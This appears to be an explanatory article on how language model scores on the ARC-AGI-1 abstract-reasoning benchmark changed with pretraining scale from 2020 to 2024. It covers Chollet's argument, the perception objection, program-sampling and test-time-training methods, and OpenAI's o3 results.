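# Pretraining scale and the ARC-AGI-1 scores of language models, 2020–2024

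## ARC-AGI-1 and what language models scored on it from 2020 to 2024

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one fragment (a "token") at a time. The first and usually the largest stage of building one is pretraining, in which developers adjust the network's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, so that it better predicts each next token in a very large collection of text. Pretraining scale is the amount of computation, data and parameters used in that stage. Between 2020 and 2024 developers increased it roughly a hundredfold, and scores on most tests of knowledge, coding and mathematics rose with it.

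François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. It is a collection of visual puzzles meant to measure how well a system handles problems it has never met. Chollet later co-founded ARC Prize, which runs competitions on the puzzles and tests commercial models on them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (December 2024) reported that the scores of OpenAI's language models rose from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. Chollet took this as evidence that larger pretraining does not by itself produce the ability to handle new tasks. How strongly the scores support that conclusion depends on which puzzles each model was given, and in what form.

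### What a task looks like

Each ARC-AGI-1 task shows a few pairs of grids in which the same unstated rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The test taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new input, building the whole output grid, including choosing its size. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes a median of three example pairs per task, grids of up to 30 by 30 cells, ten possible values per cell (people see them as colours), and two attempts at each test input. Only an exact match counts, so a grid with one wrong cell gets no credit. The rules draw on ideas that small children already have, such as objects, counting and simple geometry, and need no language or general knowledge.

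ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* contains a task small enough to do by hand. Here 0 is the background and the other digits stand for colours:

```
          input    output
pair 1    1 0      1 1
          0 0      1 1

pair 2    0 0      4 4
          4 0      4 4

pair 3    0 0      6 6
          6 0      6 6

test      0 0      ?
          0 8
```

Each input has one coloured cell, and each output is a grid filled with that colour, so the answer is four 8s. Even in a task this simple, a wrong rule can fit all the examples. The coloured cell is in the left column in all three example pairs, so "fill the grid with the colour found on the left" fits all three but fails on the test, where the 8 is on the right. The colour 8 doesn't appear in the examples either, so a solver has to pick a rule that still works when both the position and the colour are new.

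A language model gets the task as text. Mirchandani, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines*, wrote each grid as rows of digits under the words "input" and "output". In that layout the first pair and the test input become:

```
input:
1, 0
0, 0
output:
1, 1
1, 1
---
input:
0, 0
0, 8
output:
```

The model continues from the last line, and the experimenter compares the digits it produces with the correct grid. This method, called direct prompting, uses no search, outside tools, or further training on the task.

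This format affects the scores in two ways. First, the model reads a single stream of tokens, so two cells that touch vertically in a 30-column grid are at least 30 tokens apart. Second, the tokens may not line up with the cells. Many models group several characters into one token, so a row written as "8686" may be read as two tokens for "86", which hides the pattern of single digits. Mirchandani and colleagues traced the near-zero scores of many earlier models on the ARC puzzles in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, to this second problem. Putting a space or comma between the digits helps. *Understanding LLMs' Fluid Intelligence Deficiency* (2025) compared text grids with images on 100 tasks, and GPT-4o did best with text alone.

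### The task sets and the human results

ARC-AGI-1 has 1,000 tasks in four sets, and a score means little without the name of its set. The training set has 400 easier public tasks that introduce the format, and the public evaluation set has 400 harder ones. Another 100 tasks form the private set, which the organisers use only in a competition on machines without internet access. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1* dates the remaining 100, the semi-private set, to mid-2024. Staff picked these by hand to test commercial models through their online interfaces, so the companies' servers receive the unpublished tasks.

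The organisers intended the three evaluation sets to be equally hard, but when they opened a public leaderboard in 2024, they found that the sets differed in difficulty. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* gives the example of icecuber, the program-search entry that won the 2020 competition, which scored 39% on the public evaluation set and 17% on the semi-private one. Some of that drop is probably specific to icecuber, since its developer designed its operations after solving 100 of the public evaluation tasks by hand. But every language model on the leaderboard also scored lower on the semi-private tasks. ARC Prize listed small samples, uneven difficulty and contamination as possible reasons. Contamination is possible because the public tasks and their solutions are on GitHub, a code-sharing site that many developers include in their pretraining data.

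Human scores on ARC-AGI-1 vary widely, although its tasks are described as easy for humans. Two people tried the original private tasks and scored 97% and 98%. *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) tested 1,729 crowd workers on the 800 public tasks, usually with five tasks per person and about ten people per task. On the public evaluation set, they averaged 47.8% at the first attempt, 60.2% within two and 64.2% within three. On the training set, they averaged 59.9%, 72.6% and 76.2%. About a quarter of the evaluation participants left before finishing, and the three-attempt average ranges from 55.9% to 68.9% depending on how their missing answers are filled in. For 790 of the 800 tasks, at least one participant found the solution.

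So nearly every public task can be solved by at least one person in a group of ten, while a typical crowd worker, given the official two attempts, misses about four in ten tasks. There is less evidence about human performance on the hidden sets. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced the successor test, lists the lack of a consistent human baseline on the competition tasks among ARC-AGI-1's faults.

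### Scores and training compute

ARC Prize tested GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 in mid-2024, using the same simple prompt and one attempt per task. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that GPT-4o and Claude took about 0.3 minutes per task. The GPT-3 result comes from Chollet and colleagues, who give it in a single sentence, and the phrase "near 0" for GPT-4 comes from ARC Prize's December 2024 post. The compute column is in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Its figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the training of large models.

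| Model | Public evaluation set (400 tasks) | Semi-private set (100 tasks) | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis of the compute figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 0% | no score | about 3 × 10²³ | OpenAI published size and data |
| GPT-4 (2023) | "near 0", set not stated | "near 0", set not stated | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | undisclosed; estimate from hardware and training time |
| Gemini 1.5 (2024) | 8% | 4.5% | 1.6 × 10²⁵ (Pro version) | undisclosed; estimate from other test scores |
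| GPT-4o (2024) | 9% | 5% | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | undisclosed; estimate from other test scores |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 21% | 14% | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | undisclosed; estimate from other test scores |

The fair human comparison for the public column is the crowd workers' first-attempt 47.8%, more than twice Claude's score and about five times GPT-4o's.

The compute figures for the three 2024 models are indirect estimates, because their developers published too little for a direct calculation. Epoch AI took models with known compute and fitted a curve between compute and score for each of several standard tests. It then used the curves to estimate each new model's compute from its scores, and took the median across tests. When Epoch AI tried the method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Comparing these estimates with ARC scores is also partly circular,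 because the estimates are themselves based on test scores. Saying that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet used about the same compute partly means that they did about equally well on other tests.

Taken at face value, the figures imply that GPT-4o used a little over 100 times GPT-3's training compute. *ARC-AGI-2* gives a much larger factor, reporting that base language models grew more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024. Starting from GPT-3, that would require about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The largest estimate on Epoch AI's list, which runs into 2025, is 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for xAI's Grok-3. The larger factor might be right for some smaller starting model, but it does not describe the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, so dividing the gain of five percentage points by 10,000 would understate how much scale improved the score.

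### What the line from 0% to 5% can bear

GPT-3's 0% score is from the public evaluation set, while GPT-4o's 5% is from the semi-private set. GPT-4o scored 9% on the public set.

The 5% score also comes from only 100 puzzles. At the usual 95% confidence level, it is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from roughly 2% to 11% on tasks of that kind. For the successor test, ARC-AGI-2, the organisers generally treat scores below 5% as noise. The public set has 400 tasks, so it gives more precise estimates. A score of zero implies a true rate below about 1%, and GPT-4o's 9%, or 36 tasks, implies a rate between about 7% and 12%. Chance therefore does not explain the rise, although contamination might explain part of it, since the public tasks had been online for years before GPT-4o was trained.

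The choice of endpoint matters more than the sampling error. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out within weeks of GPT-4o and, given the same prompt, solved about 84 public tasks to GPT-4o's 36. A line ending at Claude would rise from 0% to 21% on the public set, or end at 14% on the semi-private one. Staying within one company's series is defensible, but it gives a flatter line than using the best language model of each year. Claude's higher score does not lend much support to scale, though. If the compute estimates are even roughly right, Claude more than doubled GPT-4o's public score without a larger training run, so the gain came from something else, such as the data or the later tuning. Nobody outside the two companies can tell which.

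The same problem affects the whole series from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. GPT-3 was a plain text predictor, while GPT-4o is a chat model that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions and trained on images as well as text. The two also differ in the size of their context windows, which was 2,048 tokens for GPT-3. LeGris and colleagues found that the correct output grid in a public evaluation task has 235 cells on average. A task with three example pairs and a test pair has eight grids, which at that size would contain 1,880 digits before any row breaks or labels. Many tasks are smaller than this, but a good share of the larger ones would not have fitted into GPT-3's window, so a score of 0% on those tasks reflects the window size and doesn't measure reasoning.

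### Studies that tested several models the same way

The line gives only "near 0" for the period between GPT-3 and GPT-4o. Several research groups ran direct-prompting tests in that period and reported higher scores than "near 0" suggests.

In 2023, Mirchandani and colleagues tested several OpenAI models and Google's PaLM on the 800 public tasks. An early instruction-tuned GPT-3, text-davinci-001, solved 11. Its successors text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 solved 64 and 85. PaLM solved 42 and GPT-4 solved 77. The best result, text-davinci-003's 10.6%, came from a model older than GPT-4. At first sight, this is hard to reconcile with GPT-4o's score of 5% a year later.

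Most of the conflict comes from comparing different task sets. The 800 tasks include the 400 easy training ones. *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025), a later paper on neural networks for ARC, reports a success rate of 6.75% on the public evaluation half, or 27 tasks. The other 58 solved tasks must have come from the training half, where the success rate was 14.5%. On the same 400 public evaluation tasks, text-davinci-003 solved 27 and GPT-4o solved 36. ARC Prize's lower figure for GPT-4o comes from the semi-private set, which appears to be harder and could not have entered any model's training data through GitHub.

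Mirchandani and colleagues also tested for memorised answers. They replaced the ten digits with ten random tokens from the model's vocabulary, so that a grid might consist of word fragments and stray symbols. A model that had only memorised the published solutions as digits should then fail. Text-davinci-003 still solved 44 tasks on average over five random alphabets, about half its normal count. Those successes are hard to attribute to rote recall. The drop could be due to memorisation, but the odd symbols may also have made the patterns harder to follow.

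For GPT-4, "near 0" looks slightly too low. *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* (2024) reports that it solved 15 of the 400 public evaluation tasks (just under 4%) on the first attempt. It solved 32 (8%) when it got three guesses with rotated and transposed copies of each grid, which partly make up for the model reading a two-dimensional picture as a line. An informal post on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT-4 and the ARC Challenge*, reports 7% on public tasks with a bare prompt. Scores also depend on the wording of the prompt. On ConceptARC, a simpler set of 480 puzzles in the same style, *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reports 33% for GPT-4 with a detailed prompt and a worked example, compared with 19% to 25% for an earlier, plainer prompt. A gap of a few points between two models is therefore weak evidence that one is better when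 different people prompted them in different ways.

To isolate size one needs models that share a recipe, which GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-4o do not. OpenAI did offer GPT-3 itself in several sizes, and *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* includes two of the smaller ones. With 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, they solved 2 and 3 of the 800 public tasks at the first attempt, too few to show a trend. LLaMA, a family that Meta trained in similar fashion at four sizes, is more informative. The same paper has first-attempt results for all four:

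| Model | Parameters | Training set (of 400) | Public evaluation set (of 400) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 6.7 billion | 7 | 0 |
| LLaMA-13B | 13 billion | 7 | 1 |
| LLaMA-33B | 33 billion | 11 | 3 |
| LLaMA-65B | 65 billion | 18 | 5 |

A tenfold increase in parameters raised the total from 7 to 23 of 800 tasks. *Understanding LLMs' Fluid Intelligence Deficiency* also found that larger models consistently beat smaller ones on its 100 tasks, and *Abstract Visual Reasoning Enabled by Language* (2023) found the same tendency in the open BLOOM models on the training set, after converting the grids into verbal descriptions. Scale raised direct-prompting scores, but from a very low starting point. On the harder public tasks, the largest LLaMA still scored just above 1%. The experimenters thought the trend would probably continue in bigger models but did not say how far.

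## Why the scores stayed low: Chollet's explanation and its critics

Chollet argues that language models scored low under direct prompting because pretraining gives them more stored patterns but not the ability to combine those patterns into something new, which is what ARC-AGI-1 tests. His critics reply that the models already had some of this ability, or that they failed for other reasons, such as misreading the grids.

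### The definition behind the test

Chollet introduced the puzzles in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which defines a system's intelligence as its efficiency in acquiring skills over a range of tasks, given what it knew at the start (its priors), how much practice it had, and how far the tasks depart from that practice. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice, the more intelligent one becomes more skilled at tasks that weren't known in advance. On this view, skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce it by building in the answers or supplying unlimited training data.

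He also gave a formula for how far a task departs from practice, which he called generalisation difficulty. Write H(s) for the length of the shortest program that produces s, and H(s | t) for the length of the shortest program that produces s when given t. Let T be the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training examples, and S the shortest one that does well enough on the test. Then:

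```
generalisation difficulty = H(S | T) / H(S)
```

A task's difficulty ranges from 0 to 1. At 0, the shortest rule that fits the examples also works on the test. Near 1, the solver has to write most of the solution from scratch. If "fill the grid with the colour found on the left" were the shortest rule fitting the three examples in the colour-filling task above, the task's difficulty would be above 0, because that rule needs editing before it works on the test.

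Chollet did not calculate this number for the ARC-AGI-1 tasks, and he listed the omission among the test's weaknesses. The claim that the tasks are highly novel therefore rests on how he made them. He also did not present his definition of intelligence as the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his paper, expresses doubt that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, but it treats such efficiency as one manifestation of intelligence, which is enough for the argument about language models.

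### Chollet's argument

Chollet argues first that nobody can prepare for the tasks. People designed each one with its own rule, and Chollet mostly avoided generating tasks by program because a developer could then reverse-engineer the generator and solve them all at once. He set out the rest of his case to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024, in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*. He said that even someone who had memorised the entire internet would probably not have seen these puzzles.

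Chollet's next premise is that a model with fixed weights responds to a prompt by retrieving a stored program and running it on the new input. He thinks of a language model as a store of millions of small programs picked up from human text, and the December 2024 post from ARC Prize summarizes his view as "memorize, fetch, apply". In the interview he distinguished two activities that people call reasoning: putting new values into a stored template, and building a new program from pieces of old ones. He thought language models were largely limited to the first. His example was the Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter of a message by a fixed number of places. He said, without giving test data, that models could handle shifts of three or five, which are common in online examples, but failed at nine, although the algorithm is the same.

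Chollet also tried to rule out explanations other than unfamiliarity. The solution to an ARC task is a short Python program, so complexity should not be the obstacle. Models fine-tuned on some of the tasks can solve small variations of them, so they can evidently read the grids and carry out the rules. He also relied on how easy people find the puzzles, but this part of his argument is weaker than he thought. He put the average person's score at about 85%, while LeGris and colleagues later measured 60.2% within two attempts on the public evaluation set.

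If models work by fetching, more pretraining gives them more to fetch. Chollet told Patel that GPT-4 had a higher level and wider range of skill than its predecessors but "the same degree of generalization". He conceded that language models generalise to some extent. A model has a limited number of parameters, so it has to compress what it learns into reusable pieces, and larger models learn new patterns from less data because they have more pieces to build on. But he held that a smooth curve fitted to data only generalises to nearby cases. Going further requires searching through combinations of the pieces, and in his view a bigger curve does not provide that search.

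Chollet's explanation implies that direct-prompting scores will stay low at any model size, as long as the tasks are new to the model. That condition makes the prediction hard to refute. Chollet said that a developer who generated hundreds of millions of similar puzzles could score very highly from memory, so he could always attribute a rising score to overlap with the training data. But he did name a result that would count against him. He said that a language model that reached 80% without training meant to anticipate the test set would "quite possibly" be on the way to general intelligence.

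### The 11% ceiling

Chollet and colleagues write in their report on the 2024 competition that no system that predicts the output grid directly, with its weights frozen, had scored above 11%, while systems that adapted to each task scored above 50%. Chollet also told Patel that Jack Cole, a leading competitor, had trained a small language model on millions of generated ARC-like tasks, and that it scored only 1% to 2% without further training on each test task.

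The same report gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet 14% on the semi-private set and 21% on the public one, both from direct prompting. Both scores exceed the 11% ceiling, but the report does not name the task set behind that figure. It does state that the organisers report record scores only on the private set. If the 11% comes from there, the figures are compatible, because the organisers kept the private tasks away from commercial models to prevent leaks. The ceiling would then be weak evidence about the effect of pretraining scale, because entrants in the offline competition had to run everything on one older graphics chip. Patel pointed out that the leading models were about a thousand times larger than Cole's.

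Chance could also easily account for a difference of three tasks in 100, but not for the 84 of 400 tasks solved on the public set, where contamination is a more plausible explanation. Claude may also have written out some reasoning before its grid, in which case its answers would not count as direct prediction on a strict reading. In any case, 11% is not a ceiling for language models in general. Claude's 14% is the better figure for unpublished tasks, and it still leaves a large gap for Chollet to cite.

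### Does learning from the prompt count as learning?

Researchers use the term in-context learning for the way examples in a prompt change a language model's behaviour without changing its weights. Patel cited Google's Gemini 1.5, which learned to translate a language with fewer than 200 speakers from a grammar book and a dictionary in its prompt. Chollet answered that the model had presumably found a suitable template in its vast training data and reused it. He added that models would do well on ARC if they could really learn this way.

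Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disputed this on the strength of an experiment he had begun a few days before Patel recorded the interview. In *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (Greenblatt, 2024), he had GPT-4o write thousands of candidate programs per task, kept those that reproduced the examples, and reached about 50% on a sample of public tasks. He then argued that the following claims cannot all be true:

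- Reaching 50% requires at least a little learning on each task.
- Picking the best of about 6,000 programs is not itself the learning.
- Language models never learn while they are running.

Greenblatt gives up the last claim but keeps the one about picking, because the best of 6,000 random Python programs would solve nothing. He infers that the model must already have narrowed the possibilities enormously after reading the examples. Arithmetic supports him, since choosing one program out of 6,000 supplies at most 13 bits of information, less than two characters of program text. Nearly everything in a correct program therefore has to come from the model.

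He was not fully convinced that scoring 50% requires learning, since brute force might get there without any, but he thought this worry applied much less to his own method. He considered memorised solutions very unlikely to explain much of the result. He also granted that GPT-4o is far worse than a person at learning within a prompt, which is why he needed thousands of attempts.

Chollet could reply that the search and checking in Greenblatt's system supply what the model lacks. He had told Patel that giving a language model a code interpreter was legitimate, and he and his colleagues classify the system as program synthesis guided by deep learning, the approach he had recommended for years. But a frozen model wrote every correct program after reading the examples. If the task was new to the model, that is recombination, however rare. The result is therefore evidence against the absolute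 version of Chollet's claim, that there is "no fluid intelligence at play". It isn't evidence against the milder version he also gave in the interview, where he said that models have a very poor ability to build new programs and agreed that they cover the earliest part of a spectrum.

### Do the scores measure perception?

Patel suggested that people would struggle with the puzzles too if they had to read the grids as strings of digits. Chollet replied that the grids are small, use only ten symbols, and are easy to flatten into a sequence.

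Several results suggest that language models have difficulty reading ARC grids. *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* reports that GPT-4 solved only 13 of 50 very simple ARC tasks given as text, and attributes much of its difficulty in identifying objects to the encoding of the grids as a sequence of text. Using images did not solve the problem at the time. Greenblatt found that GPT-4o could not extract the cell colours from pictures of grids larger than 12 by 12, and did so quite badly at 8 by 8.

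The most direct evidence comes from Mikel Bober-Irizar (writing as anokas), who sorted the public tasks by the total number of cells in their example grids in *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*. Language models did well on the smallest tasks, but models released before OpenAI's o3 struggled above about 512 cells, and most tasks cluster around 1,024. People's performance did not decline with size in the data from LeGris and colleagues. A model that can only handle small grids will get a low score on ARC-AGI-1 even if it is good at finding rules.

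Larger tasks might have harder rules, so Bober-Irizar also enlarged tasks without changing their rules. He first reran 57 tasks that o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, had solved in ARC Prize's own test, and the model solved 39 of them again. He then doubled every row and column in those 39 tasks, and the model solved 8. Random variation between runs is too small to explain the drop, because the model repeated its success about two-thirds of the time at the original size, compared with one-fifth after enlargement.

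Language models may have scored low partly because they made mistakes writing out the answer, since one wrong cell fails the whole task. Suppose a model knows the rule and gets each cell right 99.5% of the time, with independent errors. It will produce a perfect 9-cell grid 96% of the time. The average output in the public evaluation set has 235 cells, and the model will produce a perfect grid of that size only 31% of the time. If that grid had twice as many rows and columns, the chance would fall below 1%.

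Chollet's point about fine-tuned models answers only part of this. It shows that a model can learn to read grids and apply a familiar rule, but he gave no figures and did not say how large the grids were. The enlargement test would support his argument better, because a model that can apply a rule at one size but not at twice that size resembles his example of models that can handle a cipher with a shift of three but not nine. Bober-Irizar leaves open whether the fault is in the test or the models, since a general system should cope with larger grids.

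Later work tries to score the rule and the grid separately. Wen, Wang and Bilal (2025) draw the distinction between instruction errors, where the system has the wrong rule, and execution errors, where it has the right rule and applies it badly. They hypothesise that text and images each hide different features of a grid. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, asked three reasoning models for both a written rule and an output grid on the 480 ConceptARC puzzles, and then judged the rules by hand. These are the first-attempt scores for the grids, at medium reasoning effort:

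| Solver | Text | Images | Images, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| People | not tested | 73.0% | not tested |

With images, a substantial share of the models' rules captured the intended idea even though the grids were wrong, so the scores understated what the models had worked out. This supports the perception objection. With text, the scores overstated the models' understanding. Models often got the right grid from a rule that no person would use, because the digits that stand for colours also have a numerical order. In one puzzle the answer is the colour in the middle of the row, but Claude's rule was to find the rarest values, sort them by number, and return the second smallest, which happened to be correct.

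The ARC scores from 2020 to 2024 come mostly from tasks presented as text, so this study does not justify a general upward revision of them. Beger and colleagues also analysed only the rules of 2025 reasoning models. They tested GPT-4o for comparison, and it scored much lower, but whether it failed to find the rules or to apply them is still unclear.

### What brute force could solve

The entries in the 2020 competition relied on brute-force program search, which tries combinations of simple grid operations until one fits the examples. The best entry solved about 20% of the private tasks. Chollet and colleagues later found that the entries together had solved 49%, counting a task as solved if any entry got it right. A real system with only two or three attempts would probably have scored lower, because it would have had to choose among conflicting answers.

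Chollet uses this result to argue against scaling, because years of larger language models had not come close to what simple enumeration could do in 2020. But unlike the models, the programs worked directly on the two-dimensional grid, so they never misread it. Their developers had also supplied the operations by hand, so by Chollet's own 2019 standard, the programs' skill came from prior knowledge.

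The result also counts against the test. If blind search can solve nearly half of the tasks, those tasks don't require much generality, and Chollet and colleagues accept that a large part of the set is not useful for measuring general intelligence. Chollet told Patel that some tasks are redundant and that others may resemble puzzles found online, which weakens the premise that nobody can prepare for them. He had warned in 2019 that unintelligent shortcuts might exist. These flaws mainly undermine conclusions drawn from high scores. They also raise the question of why language models failed tasks that required so little generality. Chollet's account and the perception objection each offer an answer.

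### The two cruxes

Chollet and his critics disagree partly about whether pretrained models lacked the ability to recombine what they knew, or had some of that ability but did not show it under direct prompting. Patel described a common view among people optimistic about scaling, that pretraining builds the library and a fairly simple addition lets the model search it. Chollet replied that the addition was the hard part: "It is everything." If he is right, whatever raises the scores has to supply the missing ability from outside pretraining. Better prompts and more attempts should reveal the ability in an unchanged model if it was already there.

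The other central question is whether still larger pretraining would have raised the scores of direct answers. Patel noted that on some coding problems, models had gone from succeeding once in 1,000 attempts to once in 100 and then once in ten before their scores rose sharply, so scores can stay low even when a model is improving steadily. Chollet called this an empirical question. Greenblatt predicted that scale combined with tools and careful prompting would solve ARC-AGI-1. That is a different claim, because the ability could be latent in GPT-4o and still fail to show in the single direct answer of a much larger successor.

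## How test-time methods and OpenAI's o3 raised the scores

In mid-2024, the best language model answering directly scored 14% on the semi-private set. By December, the top score was 87.5%. Every system that contributed to this rise used a test-time method, a technique that uses extra computation on the task being solved.

### Thousands of programs per task

Greenblatt's experiment of June 2024 gives the cleanest comparison, because he left GPT-4o's weights alone. In *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* he asked the model for a Python program that turns each input grid into its output, and not for the output grid itself. For each task the procedure was:

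1. GPT-4o receives the grids as images and as several kinds of text, which include the position of every connected shape. The prompt also contains examples of step-by-step reasoning that Greenblatt wrote by hand, and runs to about 30,000 tokens.
2. GPT-4o reasons about the rule and writes a program. It does this about 5,000 times.
3. A computer runs each program on the example inputs and compares the results with the example outputs.
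4. If few programs pass, GPT-4o sees the 12 closest failures along with the grids they actually produced, and writes about 3,000 corrected versions.
5. The programs that reproduce every example run on the test input, and the outputs that most of them agree on become the answers.

On 100 random public evaluation tasks, Greenblatt's method scored 50% with three answers per task and 48% with the official two, with a standard error of about five points. Chollet and colleagues give its verified leaderboard scores as 43% on the semi-private set and 42% on the public one, from a smaller run that ARC Prize puts at 2,048 programs per task. GPT-4o's score on unpublished puzzles thus rose from 5% to 43%. Greenblatt's was the only entry in the leaderboard table that did not score lower on the semi-private tasks than on the public ones, which makes it hard to attribute the result to GPT-4o having memorized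 published solutions.

In Greenblatt's breakdown of results on the public tasks, the plainest prompt reached 25% with 1,024 programs per task. The best prompt, which had richer text descriptions of the grids, reached 30% with the same number and 34% with 2,048. Pooling all the prompts, for 5,120 programs per task, gave 37%, and the correction step added the last 13 points. The richer grid descriptions therefore added about five points at 1,024 programs. That probably understates how much the prompts helped GPT-4o, since even the plainest one included the handwritten reasoning, and Greenblatt did not test a prompt without it.

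With the best prompt and no corrections, each doubling of the number of programs added about three points. Greenblatt calculated that, with sampling alone, he would have needed 100,000 programs per task to match his final 50%. Chollet and colleagues estimate that his approach would need about 100 million to reach 85%. Changing the method was much more efficient than adding samples. In a comment on the blog of Redwood Research, his employer, Greenblatt reported that an updated version scored 36% with only about 256 samples per task.

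It is less clear whether a stronger model would get more out of the same search. Greenblatt did not try one, but he gave a 60% chance that his exact method would surpass typical crowd workers if used with a next-generation model with much better vision. The closest thing to a test is Jeremy Berman's work with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that he scored 53.6% on the semi-private set by having the model write up to 500 programs per task, with each round built on the best of the previous one. Claude did better than Greenblatt's model under direct prompting, and it needed fewer programs. But Berman also ran several rounds of revision where Greenblatt ran one, and a single round had already added 13 points, so comparing the two results doesn't show how much of the difference came from the model and how much from the method.

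### Training on the examples of one task

In test-time training, the developer briefly updates the model's weights on the examples of one task before the model answers it. Jack Cole's team, MindsAI, pioneered this method on ARC in 2023 but did not publish its 2024 version. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of the method.

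They started from Meta's Llama 3 models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and first fine-tuned them on synthetic puzzles in the ARC style. Then, for each test task, they made practice tasks out of its example pairs by hiding one output at a time. A task with three pairs gives:

```
practice A:   pair 2, pair 3, input of pair 1   ->   output of pair 1
practice B:   pair 1, pair 3, input of pair 2   ->   output of pair 2
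practice C:   pair 1, pair 2, input of pair 3   ->   output of pair 3
```

Three practice tasks are very little data, so the researchers made more by flipping, rotating and enlarging the grids, shuffling the colours and reordering the pairs, up to 250 per task. This helps with the colour-filling puzzle described earlier because a mirrored copy of its examples has the coloured cells on the right, so the wrong rule about the left column no longer fits. Training on both versions pushes the model towards a rule that works for either.

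The training leaves Llama's own weights fixed and adjusts a small set of added parameters, called a LoRA adapter. Write x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on for the inputs and outputs in a practice task, with the hidden pair last, and θ for the adapter's parameters. The training then makes this quantity as small as possible:

```
loss(θ) = − Σ (practice tasks)  Σ (k ≥ 2)  log P(y_k | x_1, y_1, ..., x_k ; θ)
```

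Each task gets its own adapter, which makes each correct output grid more probable given the pairs before it. The sum starts at the second pair because nobody could infer the rule before seeing one example.

The adapted model predicts the output for several rotated and flipped versions of the task, and the program undoes the transformation on each prediction. A second vote among the three most common grids from each transformation picks the two final answers. The whole process took about 12 hours for 100 tasks on a single A100 graphics chip, or roughly seven minutes per task.

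Akyürek and colleagues tested the parts of the method on 80 public evaluation tasks with the 1-billion-parameter model. Fine-tuning alone solved 5 tasks, and the full method solved 29. The method solved 13 without the flips, rotations and other transformations, 18 when it trained on single input-output pairs without the other pairs as context, and 22 when all the tasks shared one adapter. Most of the benefit therefore depended on how the researchers built a training set from a few examples.

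Test-time training and voting together raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score on all 400 public tasks from 18.3% to 47.1%. The score reached 53.0% when the researchers used a model that a Cornell team had fine-tuned on its own large set of synthetic puzzles. The two teams then added Cornell's program-writing model and scored 62.8% on the public set, but only 47.5% on the semi-private one. That gap is 15 points, and Chollet and colleagues treat a gap of more than ten as a sign of overfitting. Akyürek and colleagues had tuned their settings on 80 of the public tasks, which probably contributed to the gap. Test-time training did work on the private set, where a team called the ARChitects used it with another 8-billion-parameter model to score 53.5%, running offline on one older graphics chip.

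These models are much smaller than GPT-4o, by any reasonable guess at its size, yet they scored about ten times as high on unpublished tasks. They had also been trained on very many ARC-like puzzles, so pretraining and adaptation weren't the only differences between them and GPT-4o. *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* makes a related objection to the 2024 results in general. Chollet had wanted a test that rewards efficient learning from little data, but the winning entries relied on generated data and large numbers of candidate answers.

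Akyürek and colleagues varied model size while keeping the rest of the recipe roughly constant. Larger models scored higher before test-time training, but afterwards the 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter models scored the same. At that scale, test-time training made up for the smaller model's size. The models tested had only 1 to 8 billion parameters, however, so the results are weak evidence about models of GPT-4o's class.

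### From o1 to o3

OpenAI released o1-preview, a reasoning model, in September 2024. OpenAI trained it to write a long chain of thought (the intermediate steps) before it answers, using reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. With the same simple prompt as GPT-4o, o1-preview scored 18% on the semi-private set and 21.2% on the public one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 14% and 21% without such training, in less than a tenth of the time. The later full version of o1 did better. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024) reports scores of 32% for o1 at high effort and about 50% for the costlier o1 pro, citing Mike Knoop, Chollet's co-founder at ARC Prize.

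In December 2024 ARC Prize tested o3-preview, an early version of OpenAI's next reasoning model, at two settings that differed in how many separate attempts, or samples, the model made at each task. The last two columns follow from the token totals that ARC Prize published:

| Task set | Samples per task | Score | Tokens per task | Tokens per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-private | 6 | 75.7% | 335,000 | 56,000 |
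| Semi-private | 1,024 | 87.5% | 57 million | 56,000 |
| Public evaluation | 6 | 82.8% | 278,000 | 46,000 |
| Public evaluation | 1,024 | 91.5% | 24 million | 23,000 |

Even the lower public score is well above the 60.2% that crowd workers averaged within two attempts.

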